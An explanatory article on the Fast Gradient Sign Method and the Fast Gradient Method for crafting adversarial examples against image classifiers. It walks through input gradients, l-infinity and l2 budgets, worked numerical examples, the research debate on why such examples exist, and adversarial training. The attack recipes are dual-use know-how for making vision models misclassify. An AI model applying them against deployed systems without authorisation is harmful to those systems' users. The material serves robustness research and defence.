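# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and the Fast Gradient Method under l-infinity and l2 Budgets

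## Classifiers, input gradients and the size of a perturbation

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and the Fast Gradient Method (FGM) are procedures for making a machine-learning classifier misclassify an input. Each computes one gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, then changes the input in a single step. FGSM moves every input value up or down by the same amount. FGM moves the input along the gradient, scaled to a fixed Euclidean length. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on photographs in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). Researchers still use both as low-compute baselines, for instance in *Teach Me to Trick* (2025).

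An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The perturbation, written δ, is the altered input minus the original. Most work on these methods concerns images, where the input x is a list of d pixel values. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image has d = 784, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, with three values per pixel, has d = 150,528.

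### The loss and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a score z_k for each class k, then applies the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), to turn the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. These numbers serve as probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the highest one.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model did on an input x whose correct label is y. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x). A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

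Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker who instead holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation δ, within some allowed set, that maximizes the loss at x + δ.

Both jobs need derivatives of the loss, which backpropagation computes by starting at the loss and applying the chain rule backwards through the network. At each layer, it uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output to compute the derivatives with respect to the layer's weights and its input. The derivative with respect to the input is then passed to the layer before. Training uses the weight derivatives. The first layer's input is x itself, so one further multiplication there gives the derivative of the loss with respect to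 every pixel. This vector of d numbers is the input gradient, g.

Suppose a classifier has two input values and two classes, with scores z₁ = 3x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = 0. At x = (0.5, 0.5) the scores are 1 and 0, so class 1 gets probability 0.731. If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy loss is 0.313. With softmax, the derivative of this loss with respect to each score is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class, which gives (−0.269, 0.269). Multiplying these derivatives by the weights gives the input gradient, g = (−0.807, 0.269). Multiplying them by the input values instead gives the derivatives used in training, which are −0.134 for each of the two weights in z₁.

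The loss therefore rises if x₁ falls or x₂ rises, and it is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. For a small perturbation δ, the rise is approximately the dot product of g and δ. This approximation is called the linearised loss. With δ = (−0.1, 0.1), the dot product is 0.108 and the true rise is 0.124.

The predicted label in this example has not changed, though. Class 1 still has probability 0.646, and the label changes only once both values have moved by more than 0.25. Gradient attacks work by changing the loss, which may or may not cause a misclassification. For this reason, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, sometimes call the output of an attack a "candidate" adversarial image.

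### Targets and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label t, chosen in advance. To make the attack targeted, the attacker computes the gradient of J(x, t) instead of J(x, y) and subtracts the step instead of adding it, because J(x, t) is −log p(t | x) and lowering it makes t more probable. Both changes are necessary. Subtracting a step computed from the correct label, for example, produces an image that is easier for the model to classify correctly.

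With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks move the input in the same direction. In the example above, the only wrong label is class 2, the gradient of its loss is (2.193, −0.731), and subtracting that gradient moves the input in the direction of g. With many classes the two directions generally differ, and so does how much a success matters. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, worked with ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. They noted that an untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can produce an uninteresting error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, so they targeted the class the model considered least likely. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, left out untargeted attacks because they considered them strictly less powerful. Success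 rates for targeted attacks should not be compared with those for untargeted attacks.

Computing g requires the network's architecture and weights. An attack that uses full access to the model it is tested on is called a white-box attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition, and gives the main reason for studying such attacks, which is that they test a system against a worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and read its outputs.

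FGSM and FGM can still work against this second kind of model because an adversarial example computed on one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the result to the target model. Liu and colleagues measure untargeted transfer by the target model's accuracy on the examples, where lower accuracy means a better attack, and targeted transfer by how often the target model gives the chosen label. In their ImageNet tests, untargeted examples transferred readily, but targeted examples made by existing methods against a single model almost never led the target model to give the chosen label.

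### Norms, RMSD and budgets

Several measures of a perturbation's size can make "slightly changed" precise. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values. The l2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. Root mean square deviation, or RMSD, is the l2 norm divided by √d, where d is the number of input values.

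Suppose an image has four pixels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the perturbation is δ = (3, −4, 0, 12). The absolute changes sum to 19, and the largest is 12. The squared changes are 9, 16, 0 and 144, which sum to 169, so the l2 norm is √169 = 13 and the RMSD is 13/√4 = 6.5. The table compares these figures with those for a second perturbation, which changes every pixel by 6.5, and then restates the first perturbation on a scale of 0 to 1.

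| Measure | (3, −4, 0, 12) | (6.5, −6.5, 6.5, 6.5) | First perturbation, 0 to 1 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l1 norm | 19 | 26 | 0.075 |
| l2 norm | 13 | 13 | 0.051 |
| l-infinity norm | 12 | 6.5 | 0.047 |
| RMSD | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.025 |

The first perturbation is smaller in l1, the second is smaller in l-infinity, and the two are equal in l2 and RMSD. Carlini and Wagner note that none of these measures matches human vision exactly, and they do not say which is best. Below, we use l2 and l-infinity to measure perturbations, and the l1 norm mainly to measure the gradient.

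RMSD ranks perturbations of the same image in the same order as the l2 norm, but it can also be compared across images of different sizes. If every pixel changes by 5, the RMSD is 5 whether the image has four pixels or a million, whereas the l2 norm grows with the number of pixels.

An attacker usually has a budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation size allowed. The norm and ε together define a region around the original input. Under the l-infinity norm, the region is a box (a square for two input values, a cube for three), because each coordinate of δ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others. Under the l2 norm, the region is a solid sphere of radius ε (a disc for two values), so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the rest. At the same ε, the sphere sits inside the box and touches the middle of each face. The corners of the box, where every value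 changes by the full ε, lie outside the sphere and get farther from it as d grows.

An ε is almost meaningless without its norm. Changing a single pixel value by 8 uses up an l2 budget of 8, while an l-infinity budget of 8 allows all 150,528 values of a colour photograph to change by 8 at once.

The size of a budget also depends on the pixel scale. An l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale. An ε of 8 on the 0 to 1 scale would let the attacker replace the image with any other. Kurakin and colleagues, in their work on large-scale training, always state ε on the 0 to 255 scale, while Carlini and Wagner report every distance on the 0 to 1 scale. A model's preprocessing can add a third scale. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate their method with an ε of 0.007, which they describe as the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion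 to real numbers. On the 0 to 1 scale, that step would be 1/255, or about 0.004.

An attacker can fix a budget ε and do as much damage as possible within it, or look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. FGSM and FGM take the first approach. Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began with the second.

### The search that came before

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r with the smallest l2 norm that makes the model give x + r a chosen label l, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) under the same pixel constraint. The first term penalises large perturbations, the second penalises predictions other than l, and the constant c sets the weight of the first relative to the second. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser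 that takes many steps and uses past gradients to estimate the function's curvature. According to NIST, Biggio and colleagues independently developed gradient-based attacks in the same year.

No single value of c suits every image, so the whole optimisation has to be repeated for different values. Because c multiplies the size term, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces the label l. Published descriptions are muddled about the direction of this search. Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest c that works, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes raising c until an adversarial example appears.

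The search found an adversarial example for every image the group tried, on every network. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average RMSD over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. Liu and colleagues, who wanted examples that transfer, later ran their main comparisons at an RMSD of about 23.

The same paper reports the first measurements of transfer between deep networks and shows that transfer depends strongly on perturbation size. The group split MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. Examples computed against one network, with an average RMSD of 0.062, raised the error of a differently shaped network trained on the same half to 26.2%. They raised the error of a network of the original shape trained on the other half to only 5.9%, compared with about 2% on clean digits. When the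 group enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size left both below 3%.

The printed formula for enlarging the perturbation divides it by its l2 norm and multiplies by 0.1. Taken literally, this gives an l2 norm of 0.1, which for 784 pixels is an RMSD of 0.0036, far smaller than that of the original perturbations. The text and results make sense only if the 0.1 is an RMSD.

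The search required a lot of computation because it tried several values of c for each image and computed many gradients for each value. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes L-BFGS as having a high success rate but needing a lot of computation, and FGSM as low on both counts. The extra computation hardly matters for a handful of test images, but it matters a great deal for adversarial training. This means training a model on adversarial examples computed against its current weights, so the attack must be rerun throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that impractical with a constrained optimisation in the inner loop. Their replacement, FGSM, needs one call to backpropagation per image.

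## The Fast Gradient Sign Method as first proposed

FGSM came out of a disagreement about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the strong non-linearity of deep networks caused them. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers but arbitrarily close to every one of them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too close to linear, and that tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output. If so, an attacker doesn't need a long search, because there is a direct formula for the most damaging perturbation of a linear function.

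### The argument for a linear unit

A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. This sum, w·x, is the unit's activation. Adding a perturbation δ to the input x changes the activation to w·x + w·δ.

The argument starts from the fact that an 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should therefore give the same answer when every pixel changes by less than that, but a linear unit may not. With an l-infinity budget of ε, the attacker can choose δ = ε sign(w), which adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Each product of weight and change is then positive, so the activation rises by ε‖w‖1, where ‖w‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights. If the d weights have an average magnitude of m, the rise is εmd.

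With ε = 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale and m = 0.1, the activation rises by 0.784 for a 28 by 28 digit, which has 784 inputs, and by 150.5 for a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs. In both cases, no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. If the activation is the difference between two class scores, the first rise increases a probability of 0.5 to 0.69, and the second would outweigh almost any initial difference between the scores.

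Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an image. The unit responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if everything else in the image is much stronger. Their calculation keeps m fixed as the number of inputs grows, an assumption others later criticized.

### From the linear unit to a network

A network's loss is not a linear function of the input, but the linearised loss is, with the input gradient g in place of the weights w. The same choice of signs gives FGSM:

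x′ = x + ε sign(g), where g = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖1, the largest possible within the l-infinity budget under this approximation. In the earlier example with two inputs, the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1) was an FGSM step with ε = 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the approximation to hold because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. A ReLU unit, for example, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, while a maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Even networks of S-shaped sigmoid units usually need careful tuning to keep those units on the steep, almost straight part of the curve.

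### Logistic regression, where the rule is exact

Logistic regression is a linear unit followed by the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns the activation into a probability. The labels are y = 1 and y = −1, and the model assigns probability σ(w·x + b) to label 1, where b is a constant. The loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

The input affects this loss only through the margin, y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model classifies x correctly. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst perturbation is −yε sign(w), which lowers the margin the most, by ε‖w‖1. The input gradient is a negative multiple of yw at every x, so FGSM finds exactly this perturbation, even though the linear approximation it uses misestimates the increase in the curved loss.

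The label therefore changes once ε exceeds the margin divided by ‖w‖1. In the two-input example, the margin is 1 and ‖w‖1 is 4, so the threshold is 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues printed a loss formula for this attack that multiplies ε‖w‖1 by y, which would make the attack lower the classifier's loss whenever y = −1. The term should raise the loss for both labels.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a logistic regression model's error from 1.6% to 99% at telling handwritten 3s from 7s, where random guessing would be wrong half the time. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression, so no other attack within the same budget could have raised the error further.

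### The original attacks

In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The attack altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that the change is too small to affect the 8-bit version of the picture. The demonstration therefore depended on feeding the altered numbers directly to the network.

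The panda is a single image. The group also measured error rates over whole test sets:

| Data and model | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, softmax classifier without hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, ensemble of twelve maxout networks | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| MNIST, radial basis function (RBF) network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
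| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different changes. MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.25 lets each pixel change by about 64 of the 255 grey levels, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ε of 0.1 applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range.

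These 2014 results come from networks that had not been trained to resist attack. They showed that a single gradient was enough to break the models of the time, but they don't indicate the error rate of a current model.

### Why random noise does much less

Random noise that adds ε or −ε to each input value, chosen by independent coin tosses, has the same l-infinity and l2 norms as an FGSM perturbation. But the product of each weight and the change in its input is as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected change in a linear unit's activation is zero.

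Any particular pattern of noise will still shift the activation a little. The standard deviation of the shift is ε‖w‖2. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.1 and ε is again 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.028 for 784 inputs and 0.39 for 150,528. The sign step shifts the activation by 0.784 and 150.5, or 28 and 388 times as much. The ratio is √d, because random contributions partly cancel while the contributions of the sign step all add up. Noise would match the sign step on a 784-pixel digit only if all 784 coin tosses gave the same signs as the step.

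The same reasoning applies to a network, with g in place of w, as far as the linearised loss is accurate. About half of all noise patterns should lower the loss. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise hardly affected their digit classifiers, while adversarial perturbations of the same size caused many errors.

Noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with either +0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between those values. The networks' error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as for the network trained without noise.

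### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples. They also found that when they increased ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the network's class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the view that adversarial examples are isolated points, like the rational numbers among the reals.

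The second observation concerned transfer. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, they should make the same mistakes. Among adversarial digits that fooled both a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, the rate was lower, as predicted, at 54.3%. That is still high for a supposedly non-linear model choosing among nine wrong digits, and the group attributed it to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour.

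Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity and high dimension explain them. Their main objection is that the activation w·x grows along with the perturbation's effect, ε‖w‖1. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, both grow in proportion to the dimension d, so the ε needed to change the label stays the same.

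They tested this with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest gap between two classes. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a model at each size. Both models had an error of 2.7%. To make the models misclassify 99% of the digits, they had to move the small images along the gradient by an l2 norm of 4.6 and the large ones by 31. The large images have about fifty times as many pixels, but the attack needed almost the same change per pixel, with an RMSD of 0.155 compared with 0.164 for the small images.

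Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half almost evenly. An attacker can reach its decision boundary only by turning the right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the two classes. So a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs can have no adversarial examples, which refutes the strong claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause them.

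The argument about dimension holds up better once it is corrected. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) noted that networks are usually initialised with weights whose size is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, to keep the activation at a steady size. The effect of a sign step then grows with √d instead of d. In the example above, going from 784 to 150,528 inputs would raise the effect from 0.784 to about 10.9 instead of 150.5. The objection about ratios does not apply to this weaker growth, because the activation does not grow with d.

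Their proof covers networks at initialisation, so they also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side. After training, the l1 norm of the input gradient still grew with √d. Networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable, but their accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size.

Tanay and Griffin also enlarged existing images, and regularisation, meaning any pressure during training towards simpler or smoother functions, probably explains much of why their result appears to contradict this one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that stronger regularisation weakened the dependence on dimension and eventually removed it. Tanay and Griffin's classifier was regularised strongly enough that its weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7.

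Regularisation is also central to Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction in which the data barely varies and lose almost no accuracy, but the boundary then runs close to the data. In one of their calculations, the variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

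Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, returned to the original task of classifying 3s and 7s. They initialized the weights of a logistic regression model to the average 3 minus the average 7, then trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. FGSM at ε = 0.25 caused 59% error, compared with 99% for the original model, while the error on clean digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. Both models are linear and have 784 inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference. An error of 59% is still high, though some of the altered digits were ambiguous even to a person.

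Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested directly whether deep networks are linear over the length of an FGSM step. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and their algorithm finds every linear piece that a straight line through input space crosses. The line from an image to its FGSM example crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of normally trained networks, the median was 1.36 times as many.

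They conceded that the argument doesn't require exact linearity, since neighbouring pieces could have nearly the same slope. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They also found that in networks trained to resist attack, the path crossed up to five times fewer pieces, which makes those networks more linear than ordinary ones. This counts against the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It is less of a problem for the view that they are vulnerable because they are too steep, since a function can be linear and nearly flat.

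Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found evidence that networks are vulnerable because the loss is steep. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways, the average size of the input gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, even for attacks that took many steps. Those attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 grey levels, and the linearised loss should be most accurate for changes that small.

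Researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that the linear account does not easily explain why attacks with many steps outperform FGSM. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, the first step would already reach the best point. They propose instead that the inputs a network confidently assigns to any one class fill nearly all of input space, so every image lies close to every class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Among the 18 networks they compared, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, though this correlation does not show which causes which.

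### Why one step often works

FGSM can succeed even if none of these theories is right, because it only needs the loss to rise far enough along the line from x in the direction sign(g). Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the gradient changing by much more than its own length along the way, but its dot product with the step can still be positive if most of the change is at right angles to the step. The attack's success is therefore weaker evidence for linearity than Goodfellow and colleagues took it to be.

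Some direct evidence suggests that networks are simple enough near an image for one step to work. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots of a CIFAR-10 network's labels around randomly chosen images. Each plot shows a flat slice through input space, with the gradient along one axis and a random perpendicular direction along the other. The boundaries between labels are close to straight. A slice covers only two of 3,072 dimensions, but one is the direction that a one-step l2 attack uses.

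Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) also proved, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, that one step works on a simplified kind of network with random weights, where the sign of a single output gives the label. For an input of length √d, with high probability, the sizes of the output and its gradient stay roughly constant as d increases. The gradient also stays almost constant over any distance much smaller than √d, so a step of roughly constant length is enough to change the output's sign. That step is about 1/√d of the input's length, or around 0.25% for 150,528 inputs, up to a constant factor.

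Bubeck and colleagues see their theorems as confirming the linear hypothesis. Their proof did not cover networks whose width grows exponentially with d, so extremely wide networks could still have been safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the result to those widths and to networks with more layers. Their proof also requires less, because the network only has to be close to linear along the gradient, not in other directions.

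Montanari and Wu distinguish between why adversarial examples exist and why they are easy to find. Geometric arguments can show that most inputs in high dimensions lie near some decision boundary, but they don't explain why a single gradient should point toward it. Near-linearity along the gradient explains this, at least for random networks. Neither proof covers trained networks, and both use a step along the gradient itself, measured by its l2 norm, instead of the sign step that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

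## The Fast Gradient Method and the choice of normalisation

In the paper that proposed FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training on examples made by "addition of the scaled gradient". They wanted a perturbation that changes smoothly with the network's weights. The sign function jumps at zero and its derivative is zero everywhere else, so a network trained on FGSM examples learns from the altered images, but not how a change in its weights would change the attack. A perturbation proportional to g has a usable derivative, so training can take that change into account.

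This was a much weaker regulariser than FGSM, which they suggested might be because the examples were easier to classify. Another possible reason is that, if the scaling was a fixed multiplier, the network could weaken the attack just by becoming confident, since confidence shrinks the gradient.

### Virtual adversarial training

The version with a fixed length came from work on regularisation. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) wanted a network's output probabilities to change little around each training input, including inputs without labels. They measured the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The virtual adversarial perturbation r maximises the divergence between the outputs at x and x + r, subject to an l2 norm of at most ε. Training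 then penalises that divergence.

The gradient at x is no help in finding r. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at r = 0, so its gradient there is zero too. Miyato and colleagues therefore used the second-order approximation ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Among all perturbations of a given length, this is largest along H's dominant eigenvector, the direction in which the divergence curves most. Computing eigenvectors exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, so they used a shortcut:

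1. Draw a random vector d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at the nearby point x + ξd, where ξ is a small number.
3. Divide that gradient by its l2 norm to get a new d, and repeat if necessary.
4. Use εd as the perturbation.

One round was enough in their experiments. The result has the same form as FGM, ε times a gradient divided by its l2 norm, but the gradient is of a different function. The division is essential because the gradient in step 2 is approximately ξHd, so its length depends on the arbitrary choice of ξ.

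For comparison, the group ran ordinary adversarial training, which uses labels, under both l-infinity and l2 budgets. They tuned ε for each method on separate validation digits, then averaged the error on clean MNIST test digits over ten runs.

| Training method | Range of ε searched | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added regularisation | none | 1.11% |
| Random perturbations | 5 to 15 (l2) | 0.843% |
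| Adversarial, l-infinity budget | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.788% |
| Adversarial, l2 budget | 1 to 3 | 0.708% |
| Virtual adversarial | 1 to 3 (l2) | 0.637% |

The two adversarial ranges cover similar sizes, since a sign step of 0.05 to 0.1 on all 784 pixels has an l2 norm of 1.4 to 2.8. The l2 version did better by 8 digits in 10,000. The margin is small, but it runs against the earlier finding that the unsigned step regularises poorly. Random perturbations did worse than either, although the search allowed them to be several times longer.

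Miyato and colleagues also tried including the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights. This derivative had made the scaled gradient attractive in 2014, but they found it volatile and got better results by ignoring it. Like FGSM training, their method treats each perturbation as a constant once computed.

Because the method needs no labels, it helped most where labels were scarce. With 100 labelled digits and the rest of the training set unlabelled, the error was 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for a plain network trained on the labelled digits alone. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) presented a later version with an added term that encourages confident predictions. This version set records at the time for semi-supervised learning on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

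### Four treatments of the gradient

FGM and FGSM are two of four common ways to turn g into a perturbation. The table gives all four formulas and the perturbation each produces for the earlier two-input example, where g = (−0.807, 0.269), with ε = 0.1. It assumes that no entry of g is zero and leaves out clipping to the valid range.

| Treatment of g | Perturbation δ | Fixed across inputs | Varies across inputs | Example |
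| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw gradient | εg | only the multiplier ε | every measure of size | (−0.081, 0.027) |
| Division by the l2 norm (FGM) | εg/‖g‖2 | l2 norm, at ε | largest change, from ε/√d to ε | (−0.095, 0.032) |
| Division by the largest absolute entry | εg/‖g‖∞ | largest change, at ε | l2 norm, from ε to ε√d | (−0.100, 0.033) |
| Sign (FGSM) | ε sign(g) | size of every change, and so both norms | only the signs | (−0.100, 0.100) |

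The first three perturbations point in the same direction and differ only in length. In all of them, x₁ moves three times as far as x₂ because the loss is three times as sensitive to x₁. Only the sign step changes the direction, because it moves both inputs by the same amount.

Dividing the gradient by its largest entry satisfies the same l-infinity budget as FGSM but usually leaves part of it unused, because the most sensitive pixel changes by ε and the others by less. If one pixel dominates the gradient, the others barely change, and the l2 norm of the perturbation is close to ε. If all the entries have the same magnitude, the result is identical to FGSM. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, the l2 norm can therefore differ between images by a factor of up to 388. FGM keeps the l2 norm fixed, but its largest pixel change can differ between images by the same factor.

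Kurakin and colleagues included both of these normalised steps in their ImageNet training experiments, as "Fast grad. L2" and "Fast grad. L∞", alongside FGSM with an ε of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, so a perturbation with an l2 norm of 16 has an RMSD of only 0.03 grey levels. If they used the same range of ε for the l2 step, its perturbations were about 500 times smaller than FGSM's. That would fit their finding that the network trained on l2 examples had the same accuracy on clean images, 76.8%, as a network trained without adversarial examples.

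The differences in length disappear if the attacker searches for the length separately. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, introduced the raw gradient as "fast gradient value" and used it this way. They moved each image along g in increasing steps until the label changed, then used a binary search to find the shortest distance that still changed it. Multiplying g by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so all three unsigned treatments would have produced essentially the same images. They argued that pixels with larger gradients should change more if the aim is to raise the loss with little distortion, which favours the unsigned direction. They observed that sign perturbations covered almost the whole image, including the background, while gradient perturbations were concentrated in fewer places.

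Later descriptions often leave out the search. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the fast gradient value perturbation as g, with no multiplier, and notes that nothing limits the change to each pixel. Taken literally, that formula describes a different and much less reliable attack.

### Why the raw gradient makes a poor step

The main problem with a raw step is that its length depends on the model's confidence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

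g = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

Here ∇z_i is the gradient of the score for class i with respect to the input, and p_i is that class's probability. If the model is confident and correct, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0. Each score gradient then has a coefficient near zero, so g is tiny even when the score gradients are large.

In the two-input example, the scores are 1 and 0, and g has length 0.85. Multiplying both scores by 10 doesn't change any predicted label or the input's distance from the decision boundary. But it raises the probability of class 1 from 0.731 to 0.99995 and shrinks the length of g by a factor of about 590, to 0.0014. The raw step shrinks by the same factor, while the other three steps in the table don't change.

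Raw steps also tend to be shortest for the inputs that need the largest change. For a linear classifier, these are the inputs farthest from the decision boundary. It classifies them with the most confidence, so their gradients are the smallest.

AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial from a security group, reports gradients with l2 lengths from 0.000002 to 0.003 for a sample of CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet, a common type of image network. The pixels ran from −1 to 1, so one grey level was about 0.008. With ε = 1, even the longest step would be shorter than a change of one grey level in a single pixel. Raising ε to 500,000 would give the shortest step a length of 1, but the longest would then have a length of 1,500, far more than the distance between any two images on that scale, so no single multiplier suits both images. The raw attack failed in the tutorial, and dividing the gradient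 by its l2 norm made the attack much more successful.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) provides a larger set of measurements. It sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by the average magnitude of the gradients an attacker would use. On an ordinary network, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. The proposed defence divides the network's scores by a constant, here 100, during training and removes the division afterwards, which makes the network extremely confident. With the defence, 172 images were above 0.001 and 7,908 were below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper interpreted the smaller gradients as a sign of a smoother model. That doesn't follow, because gradients can shrink by any factor without the boundary moving, as the two-input example shows. Carlini and Wagner later broke the defence.

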